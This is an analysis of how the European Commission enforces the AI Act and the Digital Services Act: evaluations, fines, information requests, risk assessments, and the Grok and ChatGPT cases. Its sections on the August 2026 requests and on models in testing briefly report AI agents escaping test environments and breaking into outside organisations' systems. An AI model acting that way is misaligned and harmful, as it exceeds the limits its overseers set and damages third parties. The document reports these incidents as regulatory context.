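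A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, so a provider will rarely remove an evaluator this way. Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The AI Act's arrangement is more independent, but it applies only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model, while DSA audits happen every year.

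### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission may open formal proceedings when it is considering a fine under Article 101. It can request information, test a model or ask for measures without opening proceedings first.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before imposing the measure, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

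Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, and its order can keep a model off the market. The DSA requires an end date for such an order, but Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation does not mention one.

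The power to order interim measures may also be legally weaker than it looks. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not separately provide for it. The European Commission created it in its own implementing regulation, whose stated legal basis is two provisions on arranging evaluations and on procedure in fining cases. A company whose model the Commission had blocked could argue that such a drastic step needed a basis in the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that Article 18 of the 2019 regulation already allows urgent action without a prior hearing. The Commission's argument looks reasonable to me for a short emergency order, but less so for an open-ended one.

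The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, a week more than under the DSA, and can ask for an extension. Its answer is limited to 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes, and must use at least 12-point type.

**Access to the file.** After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can see every document mentioned in them, with confidential passages redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not pass on what they read. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. X's advisers received similar terms, and in both cases the Commission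 decides how long access lasts.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ends. Each request for information, request for access to a model, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts this limitation period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

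### The ceiling on fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers that intentionally or negligently breach the relevant provisions of the Act, fail to answer a request for information or answer it misleadingly, refuse access to a model, or ignore a measure under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute thinks the "relevant provisions" probably include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the computing threshold, but no court has ruled on this.

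The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is the fixed sum, which is a heavier burden the smaller the company is. The fixed sum is there because a young AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold much, and 3% of its turnover would be too little to deter it. But the same ceiling applies to a modest firm whose model poses no systemic risk, so such firms depend heavily on the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

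### Where the powers differ from those in the DSA

| | Very large platforms (DSA) | General-purpose AI models (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | With the person's consent | No express power |
| Inspections of premises | Yes | No |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms | The model, including its weights and internal state |
| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
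| Maximum fine for misleading information | 1% of income or turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Periodic penalties | 5% of average daily income or turnover | No |
| Taking the product off the market | National court, as a last resort | Commission can order it |

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission no right to enter a model provider's offices, seal rooms or copy records. The Commission can examine the model itself in depth, but it depends on the documents the company hands over to learn what the company knew and when. If managers discussed a dangerous test result and released the model anyway, the evidence is more likely to be in their emails than in the model's weights.

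Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to impose fines on AI model providers, but not periodic penalty payments. Articles 10 and 11 of the implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments" several times when they explain the limitation periods, but an implementing regulation cannot add a penalty that the Act does not contain. The drafters most likely reused wording from an older enforcement regulation.

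For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a single fine of €600 million equals 219 days of the maximum daily penalty under the DSA. That the AI Act has no daily penalty therefore matters more for the speed of enforcement than for the amount of money at stake. Before the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to its model, it must issue preliminary findings, give the company access to the file and let it reply. The company may release a newer model in the meantime. A penalty that grew every day would give it a reason to cooperate sooner.

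The AI Act is stricter than the DSA in two respects. The same company could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer under the AI Act, compared with €200 million under the DSA. The Commission can also order a model's withdrawal without going through a national court.

### The AI systems added in 2026

The Commission has inspection powers over some AI systems. The omnibus that rewrote Article 75 put systems such as ChatGPT and those inside very large platforms under the AI Office alone. It also added the powers to supervise them in a new article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*.

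For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If a company resists, they can call on the police through the national authority. National judges have the same limited power of review as under the DSA. The AI Office can also order a company to keep documents and explain how its system works. It can recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules.

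Officials could therefore inspect OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT, which is an AI system, but not to investigate the model underneath it. This limit may matter less in practice, because evidence from a genuine inspection of ChatGPT could apparently also support a case about the model. Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of "this Regulation", which also contains the rules on models. Using ChatGPT as a pretext to investigate the model would be riskier in court. The inspection power also covers only premises in the EU, while the largest developers do most of their work elsewhere.

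The amended article also gives the AI Office tasks that come before any breach. Providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems in its remit to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside check such a system needs before sale, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. Notified bodies, which normally certify products under EU law, carry out the check on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. The Commission will therefore be responsible for approving some products that it later has to police. It must notify the national authority before it bans or restricts a system on that country's market.

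Some of this will matter only later, because the omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, so the first batch cannot date from the 29th. Mondaq's date, a Saturday, may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote about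 the requests that weekend.

The requests went to two groups. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
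- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

She said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The other group, which received questions about copyright, consisted of companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies received information requests. Euractiv and Mondaq count more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and an AFP report in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) both cite a Commission spokesman for a total of more than 30 across the US, Europe and Asia. Both counts could be true if the safety group was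 small. The Commission has not published a list.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the DSA, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty. Article 91 of the AI Act does not separate simple requests from binding ones. Providers must supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not. Euractiv nevertheless reports that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. The Commission seems to have carried over its two-step practice from the DSA, although the AI Act would let it move faster.

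Little is public about the answers. In early October the Commission said that several providers had complied, but it did not name them. AFP identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission was also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that relays reporting from the news outlet Heise.

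On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests with two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These were also the topics in August, so she was probably referring to the same letters and not a new round. Public reports up to early December mention no formal proceedings, evaluation under Article 92 or fine.

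### Whether the powers reach a model in testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Article 2(8) supports their reading because it excludes these activities before a model reaches the market.

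The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. At least one duty in the Act can begin before release, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold. This shows that the drafters gave some thought to unreleased models, but a duty to notify is much narrower than liability for a failed test.

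Much may depend on whether the company was testing a model it already sold in the EU. If it was, the exclusion for activity before a model reaches the market is a weak defence. If the model had never been released, the members of Parliament have the stronger argument. The August questions largely avoid this problem, because a provider with any advanced model on the EU market must explain its security and monitoring anyway. But a fine for the attack on Hugging Face itself would force the Commission to defend its reading of the law in court.

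## The risk assessments that companies write about themselves

Formal cases are rare, and in an ordinary year the Commission learns about systemic risk largely from documents that companies write about their own products. Very large platforms report on their services every year, and developers of the most advanced AI models report on each model. Starting with the companies is practical because they can examine a feature or a model before anyone else uses it, but they also have an obvious interest in concluding that it is safe.

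### A platform assesses its own risks

A very large platform must complete its first risk assessment by the day its extra duties begin. Article 34 of the DSA names five factors that may raise or lower the listed risks: recommendation and other algorithms, content moderation, the platform's terms and how it enforces them, advertising, and its use of data. A video app assessing harm to teenagers would have to examine how it picks the next clip, whether its moderators catch videos about self-harm, whether it enforces its own age limit, which advertisements teenagers see, and what it records about them.

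The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation, such as by networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages. A platform with hundreds of German-speaking moderators and two who read Latvian may pose a low risk in Germany but a high one in Latvia.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not set a method or scale for assessing risk, so "low risk" in one company's report may not mean the same thing as in another's. This makes the reports hard to compare. Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years in case regulators ask for them.

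The company also needs a compliance team independent of its commercial operations (Article 41). The head of that team reports directly to top management and cannot be removed without its approval. Management must review the company's approach to these risks at least once a year, so executives would find it difficult to claim later that they were unaware of the risks.

### The platform chooses its remedies

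Article 35 lists eleven kinds of measures, including age checks, labels on deepfakes and faster handling of reports of illegal content. The company decides which measures suit its service. It must consider their effect on fundamental rights, because a filter that removes more hate speech will usually remove some lawful posts too.

The Commission can publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. Platforms also receive official feedback as a group. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a report that listed a wide range of dangers but judged the platforms' measures effective. That judgement deserves some caution because the report relies at least partly on what the platforms themselves acknowledge.

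### An outside firm audits the platform

At least once a year, an auditing firm checks whether the platform complies with the DSA. Article 37 limits how close the platform can be to the firm it hires:

- the firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12;
- it may audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row;
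- its fee may not depend on the result.

The platform must answer the auditors' questions and give them access to all relevant data and premises. Besides the risk assessment, the auditors check whether the platform meets its other duties under Chapter III of the DSA, from complaint handling to the advertising archive, and follows any codes of conduct it has joined.

The auditors' opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is simply "positive", they must recommend specific changes and a timetable. If they could not examine something, they must explain why. The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out its response, though it need not publish the report by then. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken.

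A negative audit opinion is not a finding of breach, and the auditors cannot order the platform to change anything. In its detailed rules on these audits, the European Commission describes the auditors' role as assessing compliance "early on". How well they do this is disputed.

### What reaches the Commission and what reaches the public

Under Article 42, the platform must send the reports to its national coordinator and the Commission without undue delay once they are complete. It must then publish them within three months of receiving the audit report.

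The European Commission's *QA audit reports under Digital Services Act* gives the timetable for the first 19 very large platforms, which the Commission designated in April 2023. These companies had to complete their first risk assessments in August or September 2023. Their first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, so they did not have to publish until early December 2024, about 15 months after the first assessments.

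Even then, the companies did not have to publish those first assessments. The duty to publish starts with the first audit report, and the Commission interprets this duty as covering the assessment from the same year, 2024. The Commission only encourages companies to publish the earlier one. So an auditor could give an opinion on an assessment that outsiders had no right to read.

| Document | When the Commission receives it | When the public receives it |
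|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessment report and mitigation measures | On completion | Within three months of the audit report's arrival, with redactions; no duty for the first year |
| Assessment of a new feature with a critical impact on risk | On completion | With the yearly reports |
| Audit report and the platform's response | On completion | Within the same three months, with redactions |
| Documents supporting the assessment | On request | No duty to publish |

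Platforms can remove confidential information from the reports they publish, along with anything that would endanger the service's security, public security or users. They must send the complete version to the European Commission with reasons for each redaction. The Commission says redactions should be exceptional and visible, for example as blacked-out text, so that readers can tell how much is missing. A company cannot claim that a whole report is confidential. To keep a passage confidential, it must show that few people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that its interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. The Commission may treat unjustified redactions as a breach of the DSA.

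A reader can still struggle to compare an assessment with the audit published beside it, because the platform must publish its latest assessment even if the auditors examined an earlier period. The Commission answers that all the documents will eventually be published, but someone checking a platform's claims may have to wait another year for the matching audit.

It is also unclear how much of the assessment a platform must publish. Article 42 of the DSA refers to a report on its "results". CDT's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024), a statement by civil-society groups, accepts that the DSA does not explicitly require platforms to publish the entire assessment, but argues for fuller disclosure based on Recital 100, which calls for comprehensive reporting. Unless a platform discloses how an assessment changed its product, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the assessment was more than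 a formality.

Most very large platforms have published their 2025 reports, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Risks to minors come up often in the reports, which also cover privacy, elections and crisis planning.

### Researchers can ask for the data

Article 40 of the DSA lets outsiders test the companies' claims. To get non-public data, a researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform is established. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying systemic risks, as the DSA defines them, or the platform's measures against them.

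If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously compromise security or confidential information. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is seeking data from Google to investigate whether the company's AI-written search summaries reduce visits to news sites and so harm media pluralism. The Irish Digital Services Coordinator handles the request because Google's EU base is in Ireland, but only the Commission can fine Google for refusing to provide the data.

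Data that anyone can see on the platform are easier to get. Researchers at nonprofits qualify too, and they apply to the platform directly. X broke this part of Article 40.

### What AI model providers must assess

Providers covered by Article 55 of the AI Act must assess and reduce systemic risk and test their models adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not require a yearly independent audit, and it leaves the practical detail to codes and technical standards.

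The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it matters only to companies with models in the stricter category.

A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will manage systemic risk across its models. The framework covers when the company will run tests, who inside it is responsible, and which results would stop a release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

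Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose.

**Risk tiers and acceptance criteria.** For these four risks, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. An invented set for biological weapons might run as follows:

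1. The model repeats what is in textbooks.
2. The model helps a trained biologist solve problems in the laboratory.
3. The model can guide a beginner through the whole process.

At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so the company has to describe a worse case before it happens. The company then decides which risks it will accept and with which safeguards. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the company has to hold the model back or reduce the risk before going ahead.

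The **model report** applies the framework to one model. It sets out the test results, the safeguards, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The company should normally give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but the Code allows a short delay if the company supplies an interim report. The company must update the report when circumstances change materially.

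Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company chooses them, whereas the Commission can appoint its own experts under Article 92. The Code makes an exception for models that are as safe as one already assessed, and another for companies that searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. Such evaluators are scarce, but the second exception could also benefit a company that didn't search very hard.

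A company's deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring may delay the deadline.

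### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in early August.

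Providers that refuse to sign still have the same duties. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European technical standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta would have to do this for all its duties as a model provider, and xAI for transparency and copyright.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commission will check signatories mainly against the Code and, under its guidelines, give them "increased trust". A signatory can thus expect the Commission to ask whether it ran the tests promised in its own framework and whether it released a model above its own limit. Companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, because the Commission knows less about how they work.

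The Code creates no legal presumption that a signatory complies with the AI Act, so the Commission could still find that a company breached Article 55 even if it followed its own framework. The Commission could also decide that the framework was too lenient to satisfy the Code. But if officials mostly check companies against limits that the companies wrote, a lenient limit may go unnoticed for a long time. The Future of Life Institute therefore thinks that outside alerts and complaints may prove important, including those from the scientific panel and from companies that build on the models.

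### The two kinds of self-assessment compared

| | Very large platforms (DSA) | Models with systemic risk (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the risk | The DSA lists broad areas; the company identifies specific risks within them | The Act defines systemic risk and the Code names four risks; the company looks for others |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The company at first, under a duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures | The company, through tiers and criteria it writes in advance |
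| Who checks | A yearly auditor whom the company pays, researchers, and the Commission | Outside evaluators whom the signatory usually needs, and the Commission if it chooses to test |
| What the company publishes | Yearly reports on risks, measures and the audit, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the Commission may reject | Assessments and measures that breach Articles 34 or 35, after formal proceedings | Inadequate compliance; it can demand safeguards or take the model off the market |

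The Code has stricter requirements than the DSA for defining acceptable risk. A signatory has to write down its limits before it knows how the model will perform, and the AI Office can then compare the result with those limits. Under the DSA, a platform can describe a risk as low without having defined a high one. Critics object that companies have too much freedom to define their own risks under both laws.

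The DSA gives outsiders more access to information than the AI Act does. They can read an auditor's opinion every year and apply for internal data, while the AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to study a model. Many AI developers publish detailed safety reports on their models anyway, but they choose most of what goes into them.

Under both laws, a company can offer its product without waiting for the Commission to approve its risk assessment, whereas a drug manufacturer must wait for approval before selling a medicine. If the Commission receives a poor assessment and does nothing, the product stays on the market. The Commission has to object afterwards, as it did provisionally over the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendation system in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

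### When a model is inside a very large platform

Some products fall under both laws. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, an AI system or model embedded in a very large platform is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and its provider is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

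The aim is to avoid making companies do the same work twice. If a social network adds a chatbot and assesses how it might spread false voting information, a second assessment of that risk under the AI Act would add little. The chatbot's ability to help someone write malicious software is a different kind of risk because it comes from the model and exists wherever people can use the model.

The presumption has limited legal force because it appears in a recital, not an article. Under EU case law, recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its binding provisions. The presumption also fits embedded models better than models that the same company sells separately to other businesses. Its logic depends on the platform having assessed the AI system, which is in doubt in the case of Grok.

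### Grok on X

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which X built into its social network. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to undress real people in photographs. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, which cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, also based on the group's research. Neither figure is a finding by the Commission.

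The Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because the chatbot's account had posted antisemitic content that summer, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. On 26 January 2026, before its powers over AI models began, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA.

European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two questions about the chatbot:

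- whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being;
- whether X wrote a separate risk assessment before it introduced functions with a critical impact on those risks, and sent it to the Commission.

The Commission also extended its 2023 case against X to cover the network's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system. The Irish coordinator is formally associated with the investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

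Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems", so X's duty to assess Grok depends on whether it legally counts as either. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of the chatbot and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Her conclusion is persuasive at least for the version that answers users on X, since X itself displayed the images to the public.

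She found no mention of Grok, which also suggests that X may not have written the separate assessment, because a platform should publish any such assessment with its yearly reports. But X could have sent one to the Commission and failed to publish it.

X did discuss child sexual abuse material in its reports. In one that Vergnolle quotes, the company called the material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". She thinks X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling their access to the platform. That approach does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph somebody else uploads.

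The case was still open in early December 2026. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* records no preliminary findings about Grok as of its 6 November update, more than nine months after the investigation began.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in the category. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, and the Commission had hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

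Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that, by the time of the designation, OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT's search function was 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, averaged over the six months to 31 March 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes a statement in which the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

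It is unclear whether OpenAI's DSA assessment must cover ChatGPT conversations that involve no web search, such as one where a teenager describes thoughts of self-harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging.

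Including the chat function makes practical sense because users type into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches the web, and the same service decides how to respond. A risk assessment that covered only responses using web search would leave out much of what people do with the product. OpenAI could reply that the Commission counted search users to justify the designation and should not extend the duties to everything else.

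A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would expand advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe. Its assessment will therefore have to cover how it selects and shows them, and the company will also need a public archive of them.

OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT under the DSA and its underlying model under the AI Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties do not correspond neatly. Recital 118 may spare OpenAI from assessing some risks twice, such as those to elections. It would be a weak justification for skipping tests of whether the model can help build a biological weapon, because the DSA assessment concerns the service and OpenAI also sells its models to other companies.

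OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra DSA duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission should receive the first risk assessment soon afterwards, but OpenAI will never have to publish it. If OpenAI uses all the time available, its first audit report will be due around January 2028 and its first mandatory public risk report around April 2028.

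## The case for leaving enforcement with the Commission

OpenAI has its main EU office in Dublin. If the DSA worked like the GDPR, the Irish regulator would take the lead in judging OpenAI's risk assessment of ChatGPT, but under the DSA the Commission will do it. Defenders argue that a single EU enforcer avoids the delays of data protection law and can stand up to global companies. They also see advantages in choosing the Commission, because it already enforces other laws against the same companies and proposes new laws.

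### The bottleneck in data protection law

When Ireland's data protection authority leads a case under the GDPR, other national authorities can object to its draft decision, but they do not run the investigation. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the speed of many of the EU's largest cases depends on one authority.

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, cite Max Schrems of the campaign group noyb, who reports that the Irish data protection authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. Zenner and Koomen have no reason to favour the Commission, since they want an agency to take over its enforcement work, but noyb itself brings complaints to these authorities. The spring 2025 edition of *Enforcement spotlight*, a regular survey by the think tank Centre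 for Future Generations (CFG), cites noyb's finding that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities across the EU led to fines.

Individual GDPR cases in Ireland have been slow. The €251 million fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in the winter of 2024–25 was for a data breach in 2018. Wagner counts eight years between the announcement of the GDPR in 2012 and Ireland's first substantial fine, which is a little unfair because the law only applied from May 2018.

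De Streel and Monti (2022) explain in *Improving Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms* that a lead authority needs both the ability and the incentive to act for the whole EU. They wrote for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Meta and Microsoft as well as several regulators. Ability means legal powers, staff and money. Incentive is harder to secure, because the users who benefit from a strict decision live all over Europe, while the host country risks losing jobs and tax revenue. Companies can also choose their headquarters with the regulator in mind. In *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, De Gregorio and Demková (2025) list this "forum shopping" among the GDPR's failures, along with delays and bottlenecks.

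Several governments supported a stronger enforcement role for the Commission. *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act* (Buri and van Hoboken, 2021) traces the Commission's exclusive powers to a group of countries led by France. In a statement included in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Germany said it expected the Commission's stronger role to "ensure effective enforcement". Luxembourg, in its own statement there, said it would be "counterproductive" for 27 authorities to apply the DSA to the same case at once. It welcomed the Commission's exclusive powers even though Amazon has its EU headquarters in Luxembourg.

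This argument works only if the Commission acts where Ireland did not. Any sole enforcer can become a bottleneck. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no EU headquarters and no other authority had the lead. Today no national authority could issue such an order over ChatGPT's systemic-risk duties under the DSA, however slow the Commission was. De Gregorio and Demková doubt that the Commission has the capacity for its growing workload. Defenders have a stronger case on incentives than on capacity, because the Commission does not depend on any one country's tax revenue from platforms.

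One Irish bottleneck may also remain under the DSA. Buri and van Hoboken predicted in 2021 that researchers' applications for internal data would overload the Irish coordinator.

### Missing coordinators and the enforcement counts

Member states had until 17 February 2024 to appoint their Digital Services Coordinators. In 2025 the Commission referred Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice because they had not properly appointed or empowered their coordinators, or had not set rules on penalties. It also sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before court. The autumn edition of CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found no public sign that the five countries had fixed the problem. Many governments have also been late in naming authorities under the AI Act.

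Some very large platforms are based in the countries that fell behind. The companies behind Pornhub and Stripchat are in Cyprus, and those behind XVideos and XNXX are in Czechia. Meta, however, would answer to Ireland whether or not Portugal had a coordinator, and Ireland's coordinator had a team of 45 in early 2025 and plans for 80.

In May 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against all four over the protection of minors. If enforcement had stayed with the country of establishment, these cases would have gone to two countries that the Commission was taking to court over their enforcement systems. The Commission has since ended Stripchat's designation because it had too few users, so Cyprus is now responsible for supervising its remaining duties.

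Defenders can also point to how often the Commission acts, although the available counts measure different things:

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 86 actions under the DSA, 20 under the GDPR, DMA and AI Act combined | From April or June 2023 (CFG gives both) to early 2025 | Actions against large technology companies, including requests for information |
| 19 actions under the DSA | May to autumn 2025 | Actions such as requests for information and formal proceedings |
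| 416 GDPR fines in Germany, 281 in Spain, 140 in Italy, fewer than ten in each of a dozen member states | 2024 | Fines only, by national data protection authorities |

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 law that limits how the most powerful platforms can treat business customers, rivals and users. The Commission also enforces this law, so the 20 actions do not measure national enforcement.

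The count of 86 DSA actions makes the Commission look much more active than a count of decisions would. A request for information counts as one action, as does the opening of a formal case, and none of the 86 was a fine. CFG attributes 24 of the actions to Article 34 of the DSA, which covers systemic risk. Of these, 17 were requests for information and seven were openings of proceedings. The AI Act had barely started to apply, so its low number is not a measure of how well it is enforced.

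The GDPR fines are better evidence for a central enforcer. Companies face the same law throughout the EU, but their chance of being fined seems to depend heavily on the country. Population explains part of the gap, though Germany's total is still more than 40 times that of any country with fewer than ten fines.

### Expertise and bargaining weight

De Streel and Monti doubt that every national authority could review the design of a platform's algorithms. Even if they all could, they would repeat each other's work. The amount of evidence can also be very large. In its competition case over Google's shopping results, for example, the Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries.

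They also expect large companies to comply more readily with one well-resourced regulator than with many small ones that might disagree. A single regulator can also apply lessons across cases it runs in parallel, so officials who have tested TikTok's recommendation system will know what to ask Meta about Instagram's. Even *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a study for the Greens/EFA political group, which has since backed an independent agency, stresses how much less enforcers know than the platforms.

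Lawmakers used similar reasoning for AI models. In 2023 the presidency of the Council of the European Union told governments that the new rules would need a "more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". In Recital 162 of the AI Act, lawmakers justified the Commission's role by citing "centralised Union expertise and synergies". I find the argument more convincing for AI models than for platforms, because few people know how to test the most advanced models and 27 national authorities would compete to hire them.

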